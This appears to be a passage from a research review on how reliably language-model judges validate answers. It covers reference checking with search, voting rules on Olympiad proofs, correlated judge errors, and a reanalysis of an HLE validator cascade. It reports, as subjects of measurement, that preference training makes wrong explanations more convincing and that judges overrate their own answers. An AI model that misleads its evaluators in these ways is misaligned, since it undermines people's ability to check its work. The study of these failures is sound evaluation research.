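As models improve, their wrong answers may also become harder to detect. *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps a judge tell if its answer is right. Across seven models, explanations from the more accurate models tended to help less, mainly when the answer was wrong. The researchers also followed one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training on grade-school mathematics problems. At an early stage, judges who had accepted a wrong answer before seeing the explanation rejected it 72% of the time after reading it. After the model was trained on which answers people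 prefer, they did so 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong explanations more fluent and removes signs of error.

### Looking claims up

Searching for information can help a judge that does badly because it lacks the right information. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives examples in which the judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted a false answer from a smaller model in the same family, then rejected it after a web search. In one example, the smaller model answered Chad when the correct answer was Libya, whose flag was once plain green. Without search, the judge wrongly confirmed that Chad's flag "is indeed a single solid green rectangle."

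Search matters most for checking references. A judge can find a wrong subtraction or a contradiction between two sentences by reading the answer, and it can often recognize a false statement about a famous event. But nothing in an answer shows whether a cited article exists, and the judge may never have seen a genuine but obscure one. An invented reference can also contain real details. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which every invented reference combined the name of a real journal with the title of a nonexistent article.

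*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) measured how search affects models' ability to check physics references. Models had to classify each of 792 references as genuine, altered (a real paper with changed details, such as a wrong year) or invented. About a third of the references belonged to each category.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 73.7% |
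| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 78.7% |

Khajavi and colleagues reached 88.9% with a system in which ordinary software looks for the closest match to a reference in scholarly databases, with web search as a fallback, and a model then compares the match with the reference. Completely invented references were easy to detect, while references to real papers with a small change were the hardest to classify. The system tests whether a reference exists and has the right details, but not whether the cited paper supports the claim.

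*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both error rates. One of its two test sets contains references that the researchers altered on purpose, and the other contains errors they found in real manuscripts. In both sets, "fake" references include real papers cited with wrong details.

| Checker | Altered set: fakes detected | Altered set: false alarms | Natural set: fakes detected | Natural set: false alarms |
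|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 never rejected a genuine reference in the first set but rejected almost half of them in the second. This model's results clearly differ between the two sets, although Shi and colleagues describe the results as consistent. Its false-alarm rate on planted errors alone would have been a very misleading guide to its performance on real manuscripts.

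They also found that general-purpose models don't reliably search even when the prompt tells them to. Their system runs a search unless it has already verified the reference, and the judge has to compare the reference with the search results.

A validator that rejects an answer for a single fake reference would lose many correct answers, even if it wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine references. If its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten genuine references has a 40% chance that at least one will be flagged as fake. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an automated pipeline classified 75 sampled references as invented, but a model with web search found that 8 of them were real.

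Search doesn't always make fact checks more accurate. In *CaseFacts* (2026), GPT-4o was about as accurate without search as with it when checking claims about US Supreme Court decisions. The search sometimes returned cases that were only loosely relevant. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) points out that a check can fail because the search misses the decisive passage or because the judge misreads it. Searching again can fix only the first problem.

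A judge may also ignore what the search finds. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges reference answers that contradicted what they had learned in training, and the judges often followed their own knowledge instead. The references were deliberately wrong, so a judge that ignored them was sometimes right about the facts. But ignoring the reference would do harm when the reference is correct and the judge is wrong.

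For an unsolved question, search can settle only the parts of an answer that somebody has already written down. It can show that a cited theorem exists and that the answer states it correctly, but the judge still has to assess whether the new argument built on that theorem works.

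## Repeated judgments and unanimous votes in experiments

UQ asks for each verdict three times, and how much this helps depends on how often the judge repeats its mistakes. Mathematical proofs are good for measuring this because experts have graded thousands of model-written proofs and several research teams have tried different voting rules on them.

### Unanimous and majority votes on Olympiad proofs

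*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared voting rules on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs for 30 Olympiad-style problems. Human experts had graded each proof from 0 to 7. Grayzel counted a 6 or 7 as correct, and 34% of the proofs met that threshold. Three inexpensive open models judged every proof. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

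| Judge or voting rule | Precision | Recall | Wrong proofs accepted (of 659) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 64.0% | 95.3% | 183 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 71.6% | 88.9% | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81.5% | 81.2% | 63 |
| Majority of the three | 74.4% | 91.2% | 107 |
| All three unanimous | 85.5% | 77.7% | 45 |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority raised precision by 11 points and lowered recall by 13.5 points. The likelihood ratio rose from 5.6 to 11.4. If only 10% of the proofs had been correct, precision would have been about 56% with unanimity and 38% with majority voting.

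The gain over the best single judge was much smaller. DeepSeek alone was only four points less precise than the unanimous panel, and it accepted slightly more correct proofs. Removing Gemma from the panel would have changed the decision on only one proof in 1,000, because Gemma was so lenient that it hardly ever rejected a proof the other two had accepted.

Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity while analyzing the data, so that advantage needed a separate test. Before grading 600 proofs not used in that analysis, Grayzel predicted that the unanimous rule would agree with the human graders more often than the other voting rules. The prediction failed, because unanimous and majority voting both agreed with the human graders on 87.3% of the proofs. Unanimity again had higher precision than majority voting (86.1% against 77.6%) but lower recall (78.3% against 92.3%).

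It also appeared on ProofBench, another set of 435 graded proofs, where unanimity had 88.7% precision and 58.5% recall, against 78.6% and 81.9%. However, the ranking of the individual judges reversed, with DeepSeek going from best to worst and Gemma from worst to best, so picking the best single judge on the first set would have meant using the worst one on the second.

All these judges saw a reference solution next to the proof, so the study tests the voting rule, not validation without ground truth. Grayzel does not claim that the results apply to judges without a reference.

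Even with that help, the judges shared many errors. All three accepted 45 of the 659 wrong proofs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only about 3, and the unanimous vote would have had a precision of about 99%. Of the 45, 32 were near misses that human graders had given a 4 or 5. The judges could only choose among 0, 1, 6 and 7, so a judge that found a proof mostly right had to round up or down. The other 13 are still well above the 3 expected if errors were independent. GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the judges on 10, so some of the "errors" may be disputes about how strictly to grade.

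### Rejecting a proof after one objection

Without a reference solution, a judge has to find the errors unaided. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that judges often overlook an error in a proof but rarely invent one. A single objection should therefore outweigh several approvals. They tested three versions of this idea:

- In the simple version, several calls each check the whole proof. This is a unanimous vote.
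- In the vertical version, each call receives the whole proof but checks only a few lines of it.
- In the progressive version, one call checks the whole proof, then two calls check its halves, then four check its quarters. A proof leaves the process after any round in which a call reports an error, so obvious mistakes cost little.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a grader on IMO-GradingBench, counting a proof as correct only if it had full marks. A single reading accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the wrong ones. The progressive version, which uses up to seven calls per proof, accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and 18.4% of the wrong ones, raising the likelihood ratio from 2.7 to 4.6. If 10% of the proofs were correct, precision would rise from 23% to 34%, so most of the accepted proofs would still be wrong.

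The next table compares the progressive version with twelve readings of the whole proof. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected.

| Model | Method | Score | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One reading | 0.78 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve readings, unanimous | 0.87 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive | 0.85 | $0.014 |
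| Qwen3-30B | One reading | 0.52 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B | Twelve readings, unanimous | 0.77 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive | 0.79 | $0.005 |

Splitting the proof worked about as well as twelve full readings and used far less compute. Majority voting had almost no effect.

Huang and colleagues then reviewed some of the proofs that the human graders had marked correct but the progressive method had rejected. In 9 of 20 rejections by GPT-5, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Another 9 concerned minor errors, and only 2 made no sense. With the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections made no sense. A strong judge's recall is therefore probably better than its benchmark score. But the graders probably also missed errors in proofs that the judge accepted, which the review did not cover, and those errors would lower the judge's true precision.

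A test on new problems was less encouraging. Gemini 3 Pro wrote proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and repeatedly revised them in response to the verifier's objections. The final proofs had apparently passed the verifier, since Huang and colleagues count the cost up to a final acceptance. With twelve unanimous readings, the proofs earned 17 of 42 points from human graders, and none received full marks. With the progressive method, they earned 22 points, and one received full marks. Two final proofs scored zero under both methods. Twelve yes votes out of twelve therefore didn't guarantee a correct proof, though six problems are very few and every revision gave the verifier another chance to accept a bad proof.

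### Strict rules and strict prompts

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had less success with splitting proofs. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge 429 proofs from ProofBench, first as a whole and then step by step, accepting a proof only if every step passed. Judging step by step raised precision from 73.6% to 89.4% but cut recall from 78.5% to 36.4%. The accepted set shrank from about 74 correct and 26 wrong proofs to about 34 correct and 4 wrong. Huang and colleagues lost far fewer correct proofs, perhaps because they prompt the judge to let minor, easily fixable errors pass.

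A stricter prompt can have the same effect as a stricter voting rule. On the same 429 proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to judge a proof correct only if it rigorously justified every step. Taking the majority of five verdicts gave 95% precision and 26% recall. A comparison of voting rules is therefore of little use unless the prompts are equally strict.

A judge can also reach high precision on graded proofs by judging their style. To illustrate the risk, Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a trivial rule for another set of proofs. It rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and otherwise accepts the proof if it contains a row of three hyphens. This rule agreed with the human graders 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because models often fail at geometry and the models that wrote the best proofs often separated sections with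 hyphens.

To remove such clues, the researchers assembled solutions to 19 hard problems with known final answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each problem. A lenient prompt with Qwen3-30B accepted 75% of the solutions with the right final answer, with a precision of 58%. The strict prompt accepted only 16% of them and raised precision to just 65%. Some of the strict prompt's rejections may have been justified, since a solution can reach the right number by a bad argument.

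Mahdavi and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this, and neither did giving it a reference solution, even though a much weaker model wrote the proofs.

When the researchers read repeated verdicts on the same proof, however, they found that at least one often identified the mistake. This favors a unanimous vote over a majority. It also suggested having a model compare the verdicts and pick the best-argued one. On 204 recent competition proofs, this method raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision from 46% to 54% and lowered its recall from 99% to 91%. Unlike a majority vote, it can give a specific objection more weight than a vague approval.

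### Proofs rewritten as separate modules

A chunk of a few lines may depend on assumptions made pages earlier. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, therefore rewrite the proof before checking it:

1. A model turns the proof into modules. Each one states its premises, its conclusion and its argument in ordinary language.
2. A judge checks each module separately, assuming that any other modules it relies on are correct.
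3. Another call collects the objections and decides which are serious enough to count.
4. The process runs k times, and the proof passes only if all k runs accept it.

In one Olympiad solution, for example, an early module proved that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative. This doesn't imply the claim used in a later argument, that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. A set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The judge spotted the gap because the module included the exact statement of the earlier result.

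As in the study of database queries, "recall" here means the share of errors found and "precision" means the share of reported errors that are real, so neither measures how many of the accepted answers are correct.

On 200 competition proofs, eight runs of the new method with GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the faulty steps. A plain judge with the same number of runs found about as many but flagged more sound steps. When the researchers scored whole proofs instead of steps, the new method found more of the faulty proofs than the plain judge did, so its false-accept rate was lower.

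Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their writers later corrected. Even after eight runs, both methods missed about 40% of these errors, and they also reported several others per paper, some of which may be real mistakes that nobody has acknowledged. A validator that rejected a paper after any objection would probably reject nearly all of these papers, often for the wrong reason. Since every paper has a known error, the experiment can't show how many sound papers such a validator would reject.

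The closest match to UQ is a small test on proofs from First Proof, a project where mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. The test used 16 model-written proofs on which the expert referees agreed. Three were essentially flawless, and the other 13 contained 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, one run of the new method found 66% of the errors, and further runs raised this to 71%, or about one more error. A plain judge found 54% in one run, and further runs added almost nothing. Further runs had steadily improved results on Olympiad proofs, but here the judge kept overlooking the same errors. All runs of the new method used the same rewritten version of each proof, so they may have shared any mistakes in it.

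### When several judges accept the same wrong answer

Other experiments show directly how often judges share errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examines the verdicts of eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six judges. A majority vote makes such answers more likely to pass, as the theory predicts. Voting worked better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones.

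Judges can also agree most strongly where one of them is confidently wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The researchers collected 252 language-model verdicts on 84 cases in which a decision model had confidently given the wrong grade. The language models gave the same wrong grade in 96% of these verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from how often each judge gave that grade in similar cases. In some of the 84 cases, the human label may have been wrong and the judges right, which would also produce strong agreement.

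Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, studied models that give the same wrong answer every time. They took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets, three of them based on professional exams, and varied each question in up to ten ways, such as by paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the original and three variants of each kind. A consistency score of 1 meant that all the answers agreed, and the researchers treated 0.8 as the usual threshold for trusting an answer.

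| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 |
| Lower consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 |

Sixty percent of the wrong answers were highly consistent, and in 77.7% of those the model gave an identical answer to every variant. Raising the threshold to perfect consistency reduced these errors only from 5.2% to 5.05% of all cases.

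The filter still reduced the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% before filtering to 5.8% among the answers that passed. But the final rate was low in large part because the models answered 91% of the cases correctly to begin with. The filter kept 93% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If 10% of the answers had been correct before filtering, the same filter would have raised that share only to about 15%.

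A second model didn't remove the problem. Of the 4,264 cases that both models answered, both were consistently wrong in 159, whereas independent errors would have produced 45. The true gap is probably larger, because the figure of 45 seems to cover shared errors of any kind, and there were 282 of those. Some questions were hard for both models, which is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for programs.

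Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among answers, not among judges. Judging differs from answering because a judge sees a candidate answer and may detect a bad step that it would have taken itself. The result applies best to UQ's correctness check, where a judge that always reaches the same wrong solution would compare every candidate with that solution. The judge may still reject a candidate that is wrong in a different way.

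### Several models or one model several times

One way to reduce shared errors is to use judges from different model families. Grayzel's data allow a direct comparison on 200 of the Olympiad proofs, again with a reference solution. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human graders.

| Model | Average single run | Three runs, unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.1% | 89.5% |
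| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.0% | 84.9% |

A unanimous vote of all three models agreed with the graders 90.2% of the time on average. Three runs of the best single model came within one percentage point of that, so repetition provided much of the benefit, at least on this small sample and for judges that had a correct solution to compare with.

Measurements of error correlation suggest a somewhat larger advantage from using judges from different model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined several models and prompts into a panel of 21 judges to check labels for online shopping. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Under Kohli's formula, the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to just under two independent votes at a correlation of 0.53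 and just under three at 0.34.

The same panel improved little when new prompts were added for a model it already included, and improved more when a model from a new family was added. This could be a concern for UQ's cascade, which runs three prompts on one model. However, the shopping judges all checked the same label, while UQ's prompts are designed to find different faults.

Using judges from different model families does not guarantee independent votes. Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and on similar tasks. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel matched its best member or did slightly worse.

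Panels can do much better when the judges have a reference answer. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models grade answers to questions about images, with the right answer available. On 400 conversations, the majority agreed with human graders 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Most of the judges would probably accept few wrong answers when they could see the right one.

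*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measures how many known errors two reviews find together. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors in a collection of code and documents. Replacing one with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. The reviewers also differed in ability, so the study can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a better one. The figures also leave out false alarms, so they don't show how many correct answers a validator would reject if it required both reviews to find no errors.

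### Models that judge their own answers

The judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested were too lenient with their own wrong answers. Teja and colleagues found a similar preference in all eleven of their judges, even though a reference answer was available. After they adjusted for answer quality and each judge's leniency, models still rated their own answers 2.6 percentage points too high on average, and the smallest model rated its own 12.9 points too high. Grayzel looked for the same effect when DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded proofs by DeepSeek-R1, an older model from the same family, and found a small difference in the expected direction, but the sample was too small to confirm it.

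*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, a test of 37 open models on nine sets of questions with known answers. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The researchers measured how much higher the share of correct answers was among accepted answers than among all answers. This gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged those from other families.

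More accurate models accepted more of their own wrong answers and more of those from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were in meaning. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers one model accepted from the other, even when the models came from different families. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not be enough if both models solve problems in the same way.

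Part of the difference may come from the mix of answers being judged. A strong model that judges other families also judges much weaker models, whose mistakes are probably easier to find than its own, which tend to be on hard questions.

Lu and colleagues suggest that another reason strong models gain so little from judging themselves is that they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check by the same model may therefore mostly repeat the first.

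Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

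## The full cascade tested on questions with hidden answers

UQ's questions have no answer key, so Nie and colleagues tested their validators on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has one. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 very hard questions. The validators judged each answer without seeing the key, and the researchers then used the key to score the verdicts.

The makers of HLE tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Like UQ's filter, this lowers the base rate of correct answers. Nie and colleagues took the text-only questions, removed the multiple-choice ones, and drew 500 of the rest at random. Five models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each answered a different 100 of these.

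Models judge solutions much less accurately without the answer key. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for errors in 237 solutions to HLE physics questions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound solutions accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected, on which guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 64% without the key and 80% with it. But the key gave no detectable help when a solution reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. It helped mostly by letting the models compare final answers, which is impossible for an unsolved question.

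### Published scores and the counts behind them

The table shows the main results. Accuracy, precision and recall are the published figures, and the last three columns are calculated from them. For example, a recall of 24.62% fits accepting 16 of the 65 correct answers, and a precision of 40% then means the validator accepted 40 answers in all. Most rows fit a pool of 500 answers, 65 of them correct, which is a base rate of 13%. A few fit 496 to 499 answers, perhaps because some verdicts were missing. The counts for o3's single correctness vote and one-verdict cascade may be off by one.

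| Judge and method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | | | | | | |
| Plain prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% | 59 | 386 | 1.0 |
| Correctness check | 30.2% | 14.9% | 92.3% | 60 | 344 | 1.2 |
| Correctness, 5 samples, unanimous | 41.2% | 15.8% | 81.5% | 53 | 282 | 1.3 |
| **o3-mini** | | | | | | |
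| Plain prompt | 24.0% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 63 | 378 | 1.1 |
| Correctness check | 28.6% | 15.2% | 98.5% | 64 | 356 | 1.2 |
| Cascade, 3 verdicts per stage | 34.4% | 15.8% | 93.8% | 61 | 324 | 1.3 |
| **o3** | | | | | | |
| Plain prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% | 51 | 195 | 1.7 |
| Correctness check | 70.6% | 22.0% | 50.0% | 32 | 114 | 1.9 |
| Correctness, 3 samples, majority | 72.6% | 26.9% | 64.6% | 42 | 114 | 2.5 |
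| Correctness, 3 samples, unanimous | 82.4% | 29.1% | 24.6% | 16 | 39 | 2.7 |
| Correctness, 5 samples, unanimous | 83.8% | 26.5% | 13.8% | 9 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Correctness, 3 reflections, unanimous | 76.6% | 28.2% | 50.8% | 33 | 84 | 2.6 |
| Correctness, 5 reflections, unanimous | 78.6% | 28.6% | 43.1% | 28 | 70 | 2.7 |
| Cascade, 1 verdict per stage | 75.4% | 24.0% | 42.0% | 27 | 85 | 2.1 |
| Cascade, 3 verdicts per stage | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% | 22 | 49 | 3.0 |
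| Cascade, 5 verdicts per stage | 81.5% | 26.2% | 25.4% | 16 | 45 | 2.4 |
| **Several models** | | | | | | |
| Correctness, 5 models, majority | 45.0% | 18.0% | 90.8% | 59 | 269 | 1.5 |
| Correctness, 5 models, unanimous | 78.6% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 21 | 63 | 2.2 |
| Debate among 3 models | 77.6% | 24.7% | 35.4% | 23 | 70 | 2.2 |
| Cascades of o3 and Gemini, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% | 16 | 24 | 4.5 |

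The best validator, the cascade run on both o3 and Gemini, was right in 85.4% of its verdicts. Rejecting all 500 answers would have been right 87% of the time, because 87% of them were wrong. Nie and colleagues also found that accuracy tends to rise with the number of model calls, but with so many wrong answers, this could be simply because longer procedures reject more.

Precision is a better measure, and the two-model validator clearly improved it. Two in five of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with one in every seven or eight unscreened answers. But it accepted only 40 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision (Wilson's method) is wide, from 26% to 55%. The interval for o3's cascade, with 22 correct answers out of 71, is 21% to 42%, so the two overlap a good deal.

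To reach 90% precision from a base rate of 13%, a validator needs a likelihood ratio of about 60. The best one reached 4.5.

The choice of judge mattered more than the procedure. With the plain prompt, o3 had a higher likelihood ratio than Claude or o3-mini had with any procedure in the table. The full cascade improved o3-mini very little, and it still accepted 324 of the 435 wrong answers. A unanimous panel of five models also did worse than three votes from o3 alone, because a judge that accepts nearly everything adds almost nothing to a unanimous vote.

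### Claude's apparent gain in precision

Three of the published results for Claude don't fit a base rate of 13%, and the table above leaves them out. We can recover a row's base rate from its three scores. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and p the precision, and count the wrong verdicts as a share of all answers:

- Rejected correct answers make up b(1 − r).
- Accepted correct answers make up br. For each of these, the validator accepts (1 − p)/p wrong ones, so accepted wrong answers make up br(1 − p)/p.

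These two shares must add up to 1 − accuracy, which gives

b = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p]

This gives 12.9% for o3's cascade, as expected, and about 18% for Claude's. For Claude's correctness check with five rounds of reflection, it gives 19.8% under both voting rules, and the scores in both rows exactly match a pool of 81 answers, 16 of them correct. Nie and colleagues don't mention a smaller pool, but they mention a limited budget, so Claude may have judged only some of the answers.

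A higher base rate raises precision even if the judge is no better. The last column below therefore applies each likelihood ratio to the same base rate, 13%.

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Published precision | Implied base rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 13% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, 5 reflections, majority | 22.6% | 19.8% | 1.2 | 15% |
| Correctness, 5 reflections, unanimous | 23.1% | 19.8% | 1.2 | 15% |
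| Cascade, 3 verdicts per stage | 20.0% | 18.1% | 1.1 | 14% |

The correction matters because Nie and colleagues use Claude's cascade to show that compound validators beat a simple prompt. They report that its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 73.2% and its precision from 13.3% to 20%. Most of the precision gain disappears when the base rates are equal, and most of the accuracy gain comes from rejecting far more answers. The o3 results support their claim much better, because o3's likelihood ratio rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with nearly the same base rate in both rows.

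### When stricter rules lowered precision

In a single correctness check, o3 accepted about half of the correct answers and just over a quarter of the wrong ones, much like the hypothetical judge in the earlier calculations. The next table compares the actual results with what we would expect from those rates if the checks were independent.

| Unanimous o3 votes | Correct accepted, predicted | Correct accepted, actual | Wrong accepted, predicted | Wrong accepted, actual | Precision, predicted | Precision, actual |
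|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 114 | 114 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 39 | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 25 | 78% | 26% |

The judge tended to repeat its verdicts on both correct and wrong answers. It kept accepting many more correct answers than expected if its votes were independent, but the excess of wrong answers was far larger. With five independent votes, it would be expected to accept fewer than one wrong answer, but it accepted 25.

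Moving from three votes to five reduced the correct acceptances from 16 to 9 and the wrong ones from 39 to 25. The stricter rule kept 56% of the correct answers and 64% of the wrong ones, so precision fell.

The cascade followed the same pattern. Precision rose from 24% with one verdict per stage to 31% with three. With five it fell to 26%, because correct acceptances fell from 22 to 16 while wrong ones fell only from 49 to 45. The drop could be due to chance, since these changes involve few answers and the interval for the five-verdict cascade, 17% to 38%, includes the three-verdict precision. Still, the data show no sign of the large gain that independent votes would bring.

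Nie and colleagues point out that they can't control which answers a stricter validator will reject, so making a validator stricter differs from raising a confidence threshold. They describe unanimous voting as stricter and better than majority voting. With three votes from o3, though, unanimity raised precision only from 27% to 29% and cut the number of correct answers that passed from 42 to 16. Only about 55 answers passed the unanimous vote, so an expert who wanted to read more than that would be better off with the majority vote.

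Reflection also did better than its published examples suggest. When o3 reconsidered its verdict in the same conversation, a unanimous vote of three accepted 33 correct answers at 28% precision, compared with 16 at 29% when the three verdicts came from separate calls. o3 probably repeated its verdict more often within one conversation, so more answers, both correct and wrong, passed the vote.

### How much the first two stages added

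The published results include no row for cycle consistency alone. Nie and colleagues plotted the accuracy of a single fact/logic check but didn't report its precision or recall. We can estimate the combined effect of these two stages by comparing the correctness check with the cascade that ends in it.

With one verdict per stage, adding the first two stages reduced the accepted set from 32 correct and 114 wrong answers to 27 correct and 85 wrong. The two added stages kept 84% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

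For three verdicts, the right comparison depends on whether the cascade used separate calls or reflection, which the paper describes inconsistently. The counts fit reflection better. Three unanimous calls on correctness accepted 55 answers, so a cascade that required those calls and six more yes verdicts should have accepted fewer. It accepted 71, and random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. Three unanimous reflections on correctness accepted 117 answers, so the cascade could have accepted 71 if its earlier stages rejected some of those.

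If reflection is the right comparison, the first two stages reduced the number of correct answers from 33 to 22 and wrong answers from 84 to 49, again with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. This is a rough estimate, since the rows may come from separate runs. It is also weak evidence of how useful cycle consistency is elsewhere. HLE questions ask for a definite short answer, so models probably seldom drift off the subject, and a relevance check has few errors to catch. There are more for it to catch in long answers to open questions.

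Adding Gemini had a larger effect than adding the two stages. If o3's verdicts were roughly the same in both runs, Gemini's cascade kept 16 of the 22 correct answers that o3's cascade had accepted and about half of the 49 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

### The gap between answering and judging

Nie and colleagues use the term "generator–validator gap" for the idea that judging a hard answer is easier than producing one. They report that o3 answered about 20% of the HLE questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy, and that validation accuracy grew faster than answer accuracy as models improved.

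These two percentages have different baselines. A model can't answer 20% of such questions by guessing, but a judge can reach 50% by tossing a coin and more than 80% by rejecting every answer. A rise in validation accuracy may therefore only mean that stronger models reject more answers. With the plain prompt, for example, o3-mini accepted 441 answers and o3 only 246.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage, because a judge that always says no gets 50%. With the plain prompt, Claude scored 51%, o3-mini 55% and o3 67%. So o3 was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but the improvement was much smaller than the rise in raw accuracy from 24% to 58%. The cascade lowered o3's balanced accuracy to 62%. It traded recall for precision, as its designers intended.

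Other evidence on the gap is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they got right in their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. This comparison is fairer when most steps are correct, because a judge that approved every step would only match the share of correct steps. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap on factual questions and another that found models better at generating than at judging, though it argues that the second study concerns a different kind of task.

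The model that answers best is not always the best judge. Nie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 judged more accurately with the plain prompt. Lu and colleagues found that larger models within a family were more accurate judges overall and rejected fewer correct answers, but often accepted more wrong ones. A larger judge can therefore make a validator worse if the validator prioritizes precision.

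### Favoritism and rankings

For each pair of models, Nie and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that were correct from the share that the judge accepted. Simple judges overrated nearly every model. Gemini overrated itself more than it did others, OpenAI's models overrated one another, and Claude overrated every model. With o3's cascade, the differences were close to zero, and the researchers conclude that the cascade largely removed the bias.

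This measure lets wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. The cascade accepted 71 of the 496 answers (14%), and 13% of the 496 were correct, so the two rates differed by only about one percentage point. But 49 of the accepted answers were wrong, and the cascade rejected 42 of the 64 correct ones.

The measure can also show favoritism where there is none. Suppose a judge accepts 78% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones from every model, the rates o3 had with the plain prompt. It would accept 47% of the answers from a model that is right 5% of the time, which is 42 points too many, and 52% from a model that is right 20% of the time, which is 32 points too many. The judge would therefore appear to favor the weaker model. This could explain some of the apparent favoritism among OpenAI's models. It doesn't explain Gemini's result well, because Gemini was one of the better answerers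 and should have looked less overrated.

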